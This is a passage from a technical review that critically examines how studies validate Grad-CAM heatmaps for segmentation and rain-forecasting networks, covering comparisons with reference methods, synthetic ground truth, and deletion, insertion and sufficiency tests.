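In *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model*, Taremi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) trained a three-dimensional U-Net-type network to outline brain tumours, using a dataset of scans from 2,872 patients. The network labels three kinds of tumour tissue and the cavities left by surgery. For each class, they summed the logits and computed Grad-CAM heatmaps from the bottleneck, the third decoder block and the last decoder block.

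They conclude that the network focuses on diagnostically relevant regions. They do not discuss how the heatmaps from the three layers differ, though this comparison might have shown where in the network the focus arises. The last decoder block is only two convolutions from the output, so its heatmaps probably resemble the predicted segmentation. Those predictions match the annotations well (mean Dice score 81%), so a heatmap that merely repeated them would also fall on the tumour.

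The bottleneck could be more revealing, but it divides each block of scan, 128 mm on a side, into only 8 × 8 × 8 cells of about 4 cubic centimetres each. The average non-enhancing tumour core in the dataset would fill fewer than three of them. A cell may also hold information from anywhere in the block, because the encoder contains modules that scan through all of it. A bright cell over the tumour may therefore reflect evidence from elsewhere.

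Taremi and colleagues also rescaled each block's heatmap to run from 0 to 1 before joining the blocks. If the highest value is 10 in one block and 0.1 in the next, both peaks appear equally red. So when a tumour spans several blocks, the colours in the combined heatmap can't be compared from one block to another.

### One forecast at a time

None of the seven studies tested whether its heatmaps were faithful. Renault and Mehrkanoon discuss earlier work that used occlusion, a method of covering part of the input and measuring the effect. They note that occlusion can be applied to any architecture, but they did not use it to check their own heatmaps.

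The Dutch studies each show heatmaps for a single rain case, although Reulen and Mehrkanoon's test set alone contains 15,293. One example shows that a deep heatmap can fall on dry land, but not that this is typical of the layer, the network or the weather. A more informative study would compute heatmaps for the whole test set and report, for each level, how much of the total brightness lies over current rain, predicted rain and dry land. The result would still be only a description, but another group could try to reproduce it.

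Rescaling can also create the patterns that the papers interpret. Suppose four cells in an 18 × 18 grid have a value of 10 and the other 320 have a value of 1. The four high cells account for only 11% of the total. If we rescale the heatmap so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, these cells become bright dots and the rest of the grid goes dark. We can't tell whether this happened in SAR-UNet, but its scattered dots are not good evidence that the rest of the grid was unimportant.

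### The case for heatmaps as a debugging aid

The strongest argument for heatmaps in these papers is that they can help find faults in a network, which does not require such precise readings. Vinogradova and colleagues suggest using them to check whether a network relies on quirks of its training images that will not carry over to new ones. Stavrou and Mehrkanoon cite work in meteorology that recommends explanations for debugging models before they go into operation. A heatmap only has to suggest a problem that somebody can then test for, as the Grad-CAM heatmaps did for the classifier of doctors and nurses.

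The Dutch dataset used for GA-SmaAt-GNet has measurements only over land, and Reulen and Mehrkanoon set all other pixels to zero. Rain therefore seems to appear and disappear abruptly at the coast. In one example, they found that the network's forecasts were slightly more uncertain along the northern coast and around two large lakes.

If an early heatmap had a bright line along the coast, we might suspect that the network treats the coastline as part of the weather. We could test this by shifting the boundary between land and missing data and checking whether the forecast changed. The deepest heatmaps would not help here, because their cells are 38 km wide.

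None of the seven studies reports finding a fault in this way or changing a network because of a heatmap. Heatmaps are also better for finding faults than for ruling them out. A bright coastline would be a good reason to investigate, but the network could still be relying on the coastline even if the heatmap is dark there, because the averaging, the ReLU and the skip connections can all hide a real influence.

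## Comparison with other methods, annotated masks and known answers

A heatmap is easier to judge when we can compare it with a reference, such as the output of a second explanation method, an expert's hand-drawn outline of an object, or the known rule behind synthetic data. Agreement should raise our confidence in the heatmap, but by less if a wrong heatmap would often agree too.

Suppose we give a heatmap a 50% chance of being faithful, and a faithful heatmap would match the reference 90% of the time. If an unfaithful heatmap would match 25% of the time, a match raises the probability of faithfulness to 78%. If an unfaithful heatmap would match 80% of the time, perhaps because the heatmap and the reference both follow the sharpest edges in the image, a match raises it only to 53%.

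The reference also has to show what the model uses. An expert's outline shows where an object is, but the model may rely on something outside the outline. In that case, a faithful heatmap will disagree with the outline, and an unfaithful one may match it.

### Blood flow in an aneurysm

In *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, Alishiri and Arzani compared Grad-CAM with three other methods on a task with a dense output. Their data came from a simulation of blood flow through one patient's brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The input is a 36 × 36 grid of blood speeds on a flat slice through the aneurysm. The output is a 36 × 36 grid of wall shear stress, the friction of the blood against the vessel wall, for a patch where the stress is high. They used 300 snapshots of a single heartbeat, 200 for training and 100 for testing.

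They trained a U-Net on this task and computed Grad-CAM after each of its four encoder stages, using the sum of all the outputs as the target score. The heatmaps have 18 × 18, 9 × 9, 4 × 4 and 2 × 2 cells. At the first stage, the highlights followed fine structures in the input, especially the boundary between slow and fast blood at the lower right. The highlights became more compact at the second stage and broader at the third. At the fourth, they showed only large-scale differences between parts of the slice.

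Alishiri and Arzani divided the input into four equal zones for the other methods. Occlusion fills one zone with zeros and measures how much the U-Net's squared error rises. Kernel SHAP fills different combinations of zones with zeros and assigns each zone its average effect across the combinations.

The third reference is a separate model that they designed so that its predictions split exactly into parts. In its simplest form, it computes the stress u at an output position x as a weighted sum over the whole input:

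u(x) = ∫ ψ(x, ξ) f(ξ) dξ

Here f(ξ) is the blood speed at input position ξ, and ψ is a weighting that the model learns. The integral over the whole slice is the sum of the integrals over the four zones, so each zone's share of the prediction is exact. Alishiri and Arzani subtracted each zone's average share over the test snapshots, then calculated the remainder's correlation with the full prediction.

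| Zone | Correlation in the decomposable model | Rank in that model | Rank by occlusion and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (lower right) | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (upper right) | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 (upper left) | 0.17 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 (lower left) | −0.02 | 4 | 2 |

Zone 3 ranked first in all three references, and the first-stage Grad-CAM heatmap was bright there too. Alishiri and Arzani take this to mean that the methods support each other.

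### How much the agreement is worth

With four zones, a method that chose the top one at random would be right a quarter of the time. The two rankings in the table put the zones below first place in opposite orders, and the rank correlation over all four zones is only 0.2. Subtracting averages may explain part of this disagreement, because a zone that adds the same pattern to every snapshot has no importance in the decomposable model, although masking it could ruin the U-Net's prediction.

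Anyone who assumed that stress depends mainly on the nearest blood would also have guessed Zone 3 without looking at the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the output patch runs from 0.45 to 0.90 across the slice and from 0.05 to 0.50 up it, so 89% of the patch lies over Zone 3.

Occlusion and Kernel SHAP may also rank Zone 3 highest because of how they mask the input. Most of the fastest blood is in Zone 3, so filling that zone with zeros probably changes the input more than filling any other. A network that only averaged the speed over the whole slice would therefore appear to depend most on Zone 3. The two methods share this weakness, so their agreement with each other adds little evidence.

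Grad-CAM's first-stage heatmap would probably have been bright there anyway, because heatmaps from early layers show sharp edges whether or not later layers use them. An edge filter with no access to the U-Net might match the references just as well. Repeating the comparison on 100 snapshots adds little evidence, because they all come from the same heartbeat in the same artery.

Grad-CAM explains the total predicted stress, while occlusion and Kernel SHAP explain the error against the simulation. Alishiri and Arzani trained the decomposable model directly on the simulation data, without using the U-Net, so it cannot show what the U-Net relies on. Its mean absolute error was also much higher, at 0.073 compared with 0.009 for a Fourier neural operator, another type of neural network that they trained for comparison.

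Another of their experiments suggests a harder test. When they trained the decomposable model to predict single numbers for the wall, Zone 3 had the highest correlation for the maximum stress, 0.84. For the average stress, Zone 1 had the highest, 0.85, and Zone 3's was almost zero. If a U-Net that predicted the whole wall had learned similar relationships, a faithful heatmap should move from Zone 3 to Zone 1 when the target score changed from the maximum to the average, while a heatmap that only followed edges would hardly move.

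A numerical comparison would also have been easy. The fourth-stage heatmap has four cells, roughly one per zone, so its ranking could be added directly to the table above. The first-stage heatmap could be ranked by adding up the brightness in each quarter. Alishiri and Arzani compared the heatmaps only by eye, as Hasany and colleagues did when they compared Seg-XRes-CAM with RISE.

Alishiri and Arzani acknowledge several of these limits. They warn that Grad-CAM may favour regions with strong gradients or activations because of the network's architecture or training. It may also miss informative regions that the network never learned to use. Occlusion can underrate a region if other parts of the input hold the same information, and masking creates unnatural inputs that can exaggerate a region's importance. On a second dense task, with irregular synthetic inputs, no zone of the decomposable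 model consistently dominated.

They still conclude that the agreement makes it more likely that the highlighted regions matter to the prediction. The masking results give some support to the claim that the U-Net relies on Zone 3, since masking changed the U-Net's own input. These results are much weaker evidence that Grad-CAM can find a region the U-Net relies on when that region doesn't also have the sharpest edges.

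### A peak inside the lesion

Annotated masks allow a larger and more exact comparison. In *PEFT-MedSAM*, Channa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net to outline lesions in 2,075 magnified photographs of skin. They then computed Grad-CAM heatmaps from its decoder for 519 other photographs and scored them with the pointing game, which checks whether a heatmap's brightest point falls inside the outline drawn by dermatologists. It did in 510 of the 519 images (98.27%), and most of the misses were on very small lesions. Channa and colleagues conclude that the U-Net focuses on the lesion rather than on distractions such as hair, gel and ruler marks.

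However, a decoder heatmap can score this well just by resembling the prediction. This U-Net ends in a 1 × 1 convolution, so a heatmap taken just before it would reproduce the logits. Its brightest point would be the pixel with the highest predicted probability of lesion, and the pointing game would only test whether the prediction at that pixel is correct.

The U-Net's most confident pixel will usually lie inside the true lesion, because the U-Net segments well, with a mean Dice score of 0.87. If a predicted lesion and the true one have the same area, a Dice score of 0.87 means that 87% of the predicted pixels lie inside the true outline. A pixel picked at random from the predicted lesion would therefore be a hit about 87% of the time. The most confident pixel should be a hit more often, since segmentation errors tend to occur along the border.

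Channa and colleagues say only that their heatmaps come from decoder activations, so they may have used an earlier layer. One of their heatmaps forms a ring around a large lesion, whereas the logits of a good segmentation would normally fill the lesion. But heatmaps from late decoder layers tend to resemble the logits, so heatmaps from an earlier layer could still have some of this advantage.

Two simple baselines would show whether Grad-CAM adds anything: pointing at the network's most confident pixel, and pointing at the centre of the photograph, where lesions often are. If either came close to 98%, the score would mostly reflect the segmentation or the photography rather than Grad-CAM.

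Even a score well above both baselines would not show that the network ignores hair or ruler marks. The pointing game checks one pixel per image, so a network could use a ruler mark to locate a lesion while the heatmap's peak stayed on the lesion. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) describe the reverse case in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. If every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, a classifier may learn to look for the cross. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the cross would look wrong to a user and would fail the pointing game.

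Some reliance on the surroundings is expected in segmentation, because the edge of a lesion is where it differs from the skin next to it. The score also seems to depend on the kind of network. Channa and colleagues found that heatmaps for a second, transformer-based network did much worse at the pointing game, although that network segmented lesions better (mean Dice score 0.94). They suggest that transformers spread their attention over many patches of the image.

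The pointing game would be even easier to pass with rain. In the Dutch training samples, rain covers at least half of every target map, so a point chosen at random would land on observed rain at least half the time. A heatmap from the last decoder layer would score well whenever the forecast was accurate.

### Answers built into synthetic data

With synthetic data, researchers can decide in advance what determines the output. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) proposed doing this for regression with a sum of separate functions:

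Y = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C_d(X_d)

Each input Xᵢ affects only its own term, so its true contribution is Cᵢ(Xᵢ), measured against an input of zero. The researchers trained a network to learn such a function and compared the results of several explanation methods with the true contributions. The network was fully connected, so it had no feature maps for Grad-CAM to use, and its output was a single number.

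*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) extended the idea to convolutional networks. Its 65 × 65 pixel images contain circular and square frames, and the network has to decide which shape covers more area. Every pixel in a square frame counts +1 towards "square", every pixel in a circular frame counts −1, and the background counts zero. The network was right on more than 99% of 50,000 test images, so it had probably learned something close to the true rule.

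The best method was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Its heatmaps had a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 with the truth. Another version, which considers only positive contributions, had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 because it could not separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

Mamalakis and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM, but we can use their data to calculate how much its ReLU would lower a heatmap's correlation with the ground truth. In one image, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circles 180. A heatmap that matched the ground truth exactly would have a correlation of 1. If a ReLU set only the circles to zero, the correlation would fall to 0.79.

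They did test gradient times input, the method that could give rain networks a separate heatmap for each radar frame. Its heatmaps had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 with the ground truth. They were too noisy to interpret on a second network, which was almost twice as deep and counted bands of moist air in climate simulations. Rain networks are also deep, so the method's heatmaps may be too noisy for them as well.

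Gradient times input also depends on what zero represents in the data. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. This gave the frames a value of 0, so the heatmap was blank inside them and highlighted only the area around their edges. Subtracting the average rainfall from a radar image before training would move the zero point in the same way, so two networks with identical forecasts could get different heatmaps.

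Domeniconi and colleagues tested methods closer to Grad-CAM. They placed geometric shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained networks to name the shape. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the shape. They used the data to test which numerical measures of heatmap quality are reliable, and applied those measures to five relatives of Grad-CAM, including LayerCAM and Guided Grad-CAM. As in the other image benchmark, the networks output a class.

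The annotated masks count every pixel of the shape as the correct answer. A highlight on the background is then clearly a mistake, since the networks were about 99% accurate and the background would not have helped them classify the shape. A gap in the highlight inside the shape is harder to judge, because a network could distinguish a triangle from a circle by one corner, and a heatmap that marked only that corner would then be faithful.

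*XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of tests for explanation methods, pairs synthetic data with models built by hand. It argues that known answers are trustworthy only with such models, because different trained models can fit the same data equally well for different reasons. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) offers a way to make image datasets in which the contributions to the output are known exactly, for regression as well as classification. This method could be a useful starting point for rain forecasting, but we still wouldn't know whether a trained network relied on those contributions.

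### Equations as the reference

For simulated physics, the reference can come from the equations. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified, chaotic model of convection with three variables. They trained a fully connected network that predicted the three values a short time ahead almost perfectly. They then used the equations to calculate how a small change in each variable would alter the later state.

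They built a separate reference for each family of explanation methods. For gradient times input, for example, they multiplied the sensitivities from the equations by the variables. When they compared methods with the matching reference, the sizes of the values had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99, except for one variant. With a reference for a different family, the correlation could fall to between 0.19 and 0.33. The signs still agreed 65% to 76% of the time, so a coarse comparison, such as asking which of four zones matters most, could make a mismatched explanation look fairly good.

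The network's explanations agreed least with the equations where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors barely grow in those conditions, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong sensitivities. A plain gradient is by definition the network's sensitivity, so a mismatch between the gradient and the equations is a fault in the network. If a Grad-CAM heatmap disagreed with the equations, we could not tell whether the network or the heatmap was wrong.

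The same difficulty arises with networks that forecast whole weather maps. According to a review by Higgs and colleagues, Tian and colleagues compared the gradients of GraphCast, a neural weather model, with those of a conventional weather model. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact, but they lacked the upstream pattern expected from the physics and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold. Baño-Medina and colleagues found better agreement between another neural model and a physical model, whose gradients both linked the strengthening of the storm Xynthia to the same narrow band of moisture.

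Both comparisons used plain gradients, not Grad-CAM, but they affect how we check a rain heatmap against the wind. If the heatmap for a town is dark upwind, it may have missed rain that the network used, or it may correctly show that the network makes little use of the rain there.

### A known answer for a whole image

The benchmarks of Mamalakis and colleagues and of Higgs and colleagues do not test Grad-CAM, and their networks return a class or a few numbers, so they do not show whether Grad-CAM explanations carry over to networks that forecast whole images. A benchmark for forecasting would need a network that outputs a value for every pixel and, if the argument in *XAI-Units* is right, has weights set by hand.

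In the small example of the eight-pixel strip, we know exactly which input pixel determines each output pixel. On the input side, Grad-CAM gave the same picture for every target, brightest over the larger of the two showers. That picture has a correlation of 0.88 with the true contributions for output pixel 3, where the larger shower arrives, but only 0.34 for output pixel 7, where the smaller one arrives. Elementwise weighting has a correlation of 1 for both. A benchmark would have to vary the target, because 0.88 would look like a success in most of the comparisons above, and testing only the larger shower would miss Grad-CAM's failure.

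A larger version could be a small U-Net whose hand-set filters move rain a known distance at a known layer. We could then check whether a bright bottleneck cell marks the rain's old position or its new one, which we can't do with a trained network. If Grad-CAM failed, we would still know what the network had used. Success would be weaker evidence that Grad-CAM works on trained networks, which combine many features in every layer and rarely have such simple later steps.

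## Tests that alter the input

We can also test a heatmap by changing the parts of the input that it highlights and measuring how the output responds. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, and the output should change quickly if the ranking is faithful. An insertion test starts from an image with its content removed and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and the original output should return quickly if the ranking is faithful. A sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted region and checks whether the network still produces the same output.

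For a classifier, researchers usually plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels changed and report the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) ran both tests on 200 photographs of hand signs. Grad-CAM's ranking had a deletion area of 0.081 and an insertion area of 0.888, compared with 0.211 and 0.605 for a random ranking. Grad-CAM clearly did better than the random ranking, but almost any ranking that put the hand before the background would too.

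### A deletion curve for one pixel of rain

The strip of eight pixels shows how easy it can be to beat chance. We want to explain the 2 mm forecast at output pixel 7, which comes entirely from the smaller shower at input pixel 6. On the input side, Grad-CAM ranks the larger shower at pixel 2 first and pixel 6 second, while elementwise weighting ranks pixel 6 first. The table shows the forecast at pixel 7 as we set one pixel after another to zero.

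| Order of removal | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All 8 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 mm | 2 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elementwise | 2 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random (average) | 2 mm | 1.75 mm | 1.5 mm | 1.25 mm | 0 |

With both axes scaled from 0 to 1, the areas under the curves are 0.19 for Grad-CAM, 0.06 for elementwise weighting and 0.50 for the random order. Grad-CAM does far better than chance even though it ranks the wrong shower first. Six of the eight pixels are dry, and setting a dry pixel to zero changes nothing, so any ranking that starts with the rain gets a good score. Ranking the pixels by how much rain they hold, without using the network, also gives 0.19. A deletion test on radar maps therefore needs this ranking as a control, alongside the random one.

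### What to measure when the output is an image

A forecast has no class probability, so we need another measure of how much the output has changed. The simplest is the change in the target score. Another is the change in the whole forecast field, such as the sum of the absolute differences at all pixels. A third is the Dice score between the new and original outputs, which suits segmentation but requires a threshold when the forecast is of rain.

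These measures can disagree. The original forecast for the strip is 4 mm at pixel 3 and 2 mm at pixel 7. The table compares three ways a deletion might alter this forecast. A pixel counts as rainy if its value is above 0.5 mm.

| Effect on the forecast | Change in total rain | Summed change in the field | Dice with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 mm shower moves to pixel 8 | 0 | 4 mm | 0.50 |
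| The 4 mm shower weakens to 1 mm | −3 mm | 3 mm | 1.00 |
| The 2 mm shower disappears | −2 mm | 2 mm | 0.67 |

Because the total does not reflect the movement and the Dice score does not reflect the weakening, it seems best to measure whichever quantity the heatmap explains. If the target score is the rain over one town, the test should measure that rain, because a heatmap for the town need not highlight evidence about rain elsewhere.

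The new output should also be compared with the original output, not with the correct answer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists the choice between the predicted and the true class as one of the design decisions that affect these tests. Suppose a network predicts a storm that never arrives, and a heatmap correctly marks the input region that led to the mistake. Deleting that region would make the forecast more accurate, so a test based on accuracy would give a faithful heatmap a worse score.

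### A benchmark for segmentation heatmaps

In March 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark that replaces visual comparison with interventions of this kind. They used three pretrained networks (DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP, none of them a U-Net) and two collections of everyday photographs, Pascal VOC 2012 and SBD. In each photograph, they took the most common annotated object class as the target. Their score is the network's average probability for that class over the annotated pixels.

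They compared four kinds of heatmap. Two were the averaged gradients of Seg-Grad-CAM and the elementwise gradients of Seg-XRes-CAM. The next, region masking, uses no gradients: it covers the cells of a 14 × 14 grid one at a time and records how far the score falls. The last is their own proposal, Dual-Evidence Attribution, which combines the elementwise heatmap G with the masking heatmap R, both scaled from 0 to 1:

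F = 0.65 · G · (1 + 0.35 · R) + 0.35 · R

A pixel at full brightness only in G gets 0.65, and one at full brightness only in R gets 0.35. A pixel at full brightness in both gets 1.23, which is more than the sum of those two values.

The deletion test replaced the top-ranked 20% of pixels inside the object with a mean value. When elementwise gradients ranked the pixels, the score fell by 22% on SBD and 29% on VOC. When region masking ranked them, it fell by 45% on SBD and 52% on VOC. The drop with the fused heatmap was between the two. The fused heatmap lowered the score more than elementwise gradients did in all 17 runs, and more than averaged gradients did in all 15 runs that allowed the comparison.

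In the insertion test, which restored the same share of pixels, region masking came last.

| Heatmap | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Elementwise gradients | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Region masking | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Fusion | 0.114 | 0.074 |

The deletion test favors region masking, which builds its heatmap by covering parts of the image and measuring the same score. The fused heatmap shares some of this advantage. The result still suggests that the gradient heatmaps ranked some influential pixels too low, but it is weak evidence for the fusion formula itself. Sakib and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their results as empirical trends.

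They also measured stability by correlating heatmaps from before and after small changes to the image, such as noise or blur. Elementwise gradients scored 0.978 and region masking about 0.82. Stability alone doesn't show that a heatmap reflects the network's behavior, because a heatmap that did not depend on the network at all could be perfectly stable.

Another part of the benchmark would work badly for rain forecasts. Sakib and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked 20% of pixels *outside* the object and counted a large change in the score as a fault, which they call leakage. But a large change means that those pixels affected the output. The benchmark would therefore penalize a heatmap for correctly highlighting rain upwind of a town, and the main deletion test would never delete that rain because it only removes pixels inside the target.

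Even for photographs, the leakage figures are hard to interpret. With elementwise gradients on VOC, the average relative change for DeepLabV3 was about 2.6, or 260%. A probability cannot fall by more than 100%, so deleting the outside pixels must have raised the object's probability several times in some images. The network may have nearly missed the object in those images, in which case even a small increase would be large in relative terms.

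### When the network misreads the mask

Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, tested Grad-CAM and five variants on a network that outlines buildings. In one test they removed every pixel that a heatmap rated above 0.4, and in another they kept only those pixels. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM and for Score-CAM, which did best overall.

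| Input | Building pixels found | Background labelled as building |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 93.6% | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM's highlights removed | 85.7% | 1.3% |
| Score-CAM's highlights removed | 49.1% | 1.8% |
| Only Grad-CAM's highlights kept | 54.8% | 72.9% |
| Only Score-CAM's highlights kept | 74.8% | 45.8% |

Removing what Grad-CAM highlighted had little effect, so the network could still find most of the buildings. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that Score-CAM is the most reliable of the methods. But Score-CAM weights each feature map by masking the input with it and recording the network's score, so it has the same kind of advantage in these tests as region masking. With a fixed threshold, one heatmap can also cover more of the image than another, and a larger highlighted area improves the result in both tests.

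In the last column, where the network received only Grad-CAM's highlights, it labelled a larger share of the background as building than of the buildings themselves. Missing evidence for buildings should have produced fewer building labels, not more. The network was probably reacting to the masked area, which looked unlike anything in its training data. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this mismatch as a fundamental weakness of such tests, and reports that different tests often rank the same explanation methods differently.

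### Foot ulcers

In *TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025), a heatmap that fitted the object well did worse in a deletion and insertion test. The paper compares Grad-CAM with attention rollout on a network that outlines foot ulcers in photographs. The network is a U-Net with a transformer in its bottleneck, where every cell exchanges information with every other cell through attention weights. Attention rollout combines those weights across the transformer's layers into a heatmap.

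| Measure | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heatmap brightness inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Brightest point inside the wound | 0.959 | 0.866 |
| Overlap of thresholded heatmap with the wound | 0.011 | 0.053 |
| Insertion minus deletion | −0.116 | −0.069 |

Grad-CAM aligned better with the wound than attention rollout did on the first two measures. Attention rollout did better on the last measure over 200 images (p = 0.038), but the average difference was small, at 0.15 of a standard deviation. Asare and colleagues conclude that attention rollout reflects the network's computation more faithfully, and that the two methods complement each other.

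The negative scores need more explanation than the difference between them, because they may mean that both methods did worse than chance. If both tests run through the whole image with the same replacement, removing a random 30% of pixels produces the same kind of image as inserting a random 70%. The two areas are therefore equal on average for a random ranking, which gives a score of zero, and a good ranking should score above that. Asare and colleagues instead treat explanations with scores closer to zero as more faithful.

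Even a good ranking could have a negative score if the tests covered only the top-ranked pixels, because the deletion images would stay close to the original and the insertion images close to blank. A random control would have shown whether the scores were negative for this reason or because the rankings were poor. The study shows that fitting the wound closely did not give Grad-CAM a better faithfulness score, but it does not show that either heatmap is faithful.

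### Searching for a sufficient region

In *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), who had earlier developed Seg-XRes-CAM, use the sufficiency test to make heatmaps. Their method first keeps only the pixels of the predicted object and sets the rest of the image to zero. It then runs the network again and computes the Dice score between the new and original predictions. If the score is 0.9 or less, the method widens the region by a few pixels and tries again. Once the score exceeds 0.9, a second stage trims the region over 100 optimisation steps towards a small, smooth mask that still reproduces the prediction.

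They compared the trimmed regions with thresholded heatmaps from Seg-Grad-CAM, computed at the bottleneck or its equivalent, and from RISE, which uses random masks. They tried two thresholds for each method. The table uses the pair of thresholds that kept areas closest in size, because keeping more of an image usually makes the test easier.

| Images and network | Method | Area kept, relative to the object | Dice with original prediction |
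|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes, U-Net | Seg-Grad-CAM | 27.4 | 0.665 |
| | RISE | 26.1 | 0.995 |
| | MiSuRe | 0.63 | 0.965 |
| Abdominal CT, U-Net | Seg-Grad-CAM | 254 | 0.431 |
| | RISE | 319 | 0.935 |
| | MiSuRe | 11.4 | 0.797 |
| Photographs, DeepLabV3 | Seg-Grad-CAM | 4.1 | 0.628 |
| | RISE | 3.0 | 0.639 |
| | MiSuRe | 0.22 | 0.810 |

MiSuRe and RISE both use the Dice score to build their heatmaps, so the comparison favours them. Even so, Seg-Grad-CAM did badly on the U-Nets. On the CT scans, it kept an area 254 times the size of the organ and still lost more than half of the Dice score. On the photographs, it scored about the same as RISE, perhaps because DeepLabV3 has no skip connections, whose contribution a heatmap from a deep layer would miss. The difference in images could also explain this result.

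In the synthetic scenes and the photographs, MiSuRe often kept mainly the outlines of objects. Hasany and colleagues suggest that outlines may be enough for the network. However, the search starts from a mask shaped like the predicted object, and the zeros around it create a sharp edge of the same shape. The network may partly be responding to that edge.

The starting point would also need to change for rain. A search that began with the pixels over a town would have to widen the region by about 30 km to reach the rain that will fall there in half an hour. MiSuRe's 7 × 7 widening step adds three pixels on each side, so covering that distance on a 1 km grid would take about ten steps. The region would grow equally far downwind, and only the trimming stage could remove that unnecessary half.

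### What to put in place of rain

A black square in a photograph is clearly not part of the scene, but zero on a radar map means dry weather, so setting an isolated shower to zero creates another plausible weather map. The test then shows what the network would predict if that shower were not there. Setting a square in the middle of a wide rain band to zero creates a dry hole with straight edges, which real weather never produces. In Reulen and Mehrkanoon's data, zero also marks places without measurements, so a large hole might resemble missing data.

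Other replacements also work poorly in some places. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on classifiers, uses a blurred copy of the image, made by averaging over a window about a tenth of the image's width. That window would be 29 pixels wide on a Dutch radar map of 288 × 288 pixels. The table shows what three replacements would do at the centre of a square shower 5 km wide, in the middle of a much wider rain band, and on dry land far from any rain. It assumes a training-data average of 0.2 mm per hour.

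| Replacement | Small shower, 10 mm per hour | Wide band, 2 mm per hour | Dry land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Blurred map | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |

Replacing a dry area with zeros cannot test whether the area matters, because its values are already zero. Blurring cannot test the middle of a wide band of rain, because it also leaves the values there unchanged. Substituting the training average changes both areas, but it adds drizzle to dry land, so a large response there might show only that the network is sensitive to new rain.

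Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, measured how much such choices matter for a U-Net that finds floods in satellite radar images. They made heatmaps by replacing patches of the image and recording how the predicted probability of water changed elsewhere. When they filled patches with the lowest value in the radar channel, dry ground appeared to be the most important evidence, because the network classifies low values as water and each patch inserted a false flood. When they used the average value of dry ground, the importance of water and dry ground varied between scenes and sometimes swapped. Shuffling the pixels within each patch mainly highlighted shorelines.

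The deletion test had the same problem. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried replacing pixels with random noise, but the network consistently classified the noise as water. They then replaced water with the average for dry ground, and dry ground with the average for water. With this scheme, the heatmaps based on the lowest value did poorly. In some groups of images, the Dice score fell sharply only after 85% to 95% of the supposedly most important regions had been replaced. But swapping the classes inserts evidence for the opposite answer, so it does not measure the effect of losing evidence alone either.

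Deletion tests are harder to interpret when the input shows movement. A Dutch network's heatmap has no time axis, so the obvious test is to blank the same 16 km cell in all twelve radar maps. A small shower moving at 1 km per minute would cross that cell in 16 minutes, so it would vanish for about three maps and then reappear on the other side. The network could infer the missing rain from the other nine maps, or it could respond to a sequence that no real shower would produce. Removing the shower along its whole path would be a cleaner test, but it would test the shower rather than the cell that the heatmap highlights.

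### Tests on weather models

Recent tests on weather models show how to handle some of these problems, but they use explanation methods other than Grad-CAM. There appears to be no published deletion, insertion or sufficiency test of Grad-CAM on any weather forecast.

The most careful example is *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models. The test used a model that computes on a graph of connected points and predicts global weather six hours ahead. Lucatelli and colleagues explained its forecasts with integrated gradients and gradient times input. They deleted inputs by setting them to their training average and measured the absolute change in one predicted variable at one place, in standard deviations of that variable.

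The researchers compared each ranking with a random order and with an order based on the size of the inputs. They never deleted the latest value of the target variable at the target point. The model copies that value directly to its output, so any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful. On 50 random targets and the 50 with the largest errors (at most ten per type of variable), both explanation methods were better than the controls at identifying the inputs that changed the forecast. This shows that a deletion test can work for a weather forecast, but the result does not carry over to a Grad-CAM heatmap, because the heatmap averages its gradients and covers only one layer.

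In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) explain a regional model's average forecast over an area such as Paris. They found that slight noise in the input changed the prediction by only about 1% but visibly moved the bright areas of the gradient map. One cause they describe is max pooling, where noise can change which cell holds the largest value and therefore receives the gradient. Grad-CAM would look stable when the gradient moves within a feature map, but only because it averages the gradient over the map and so discards its location.

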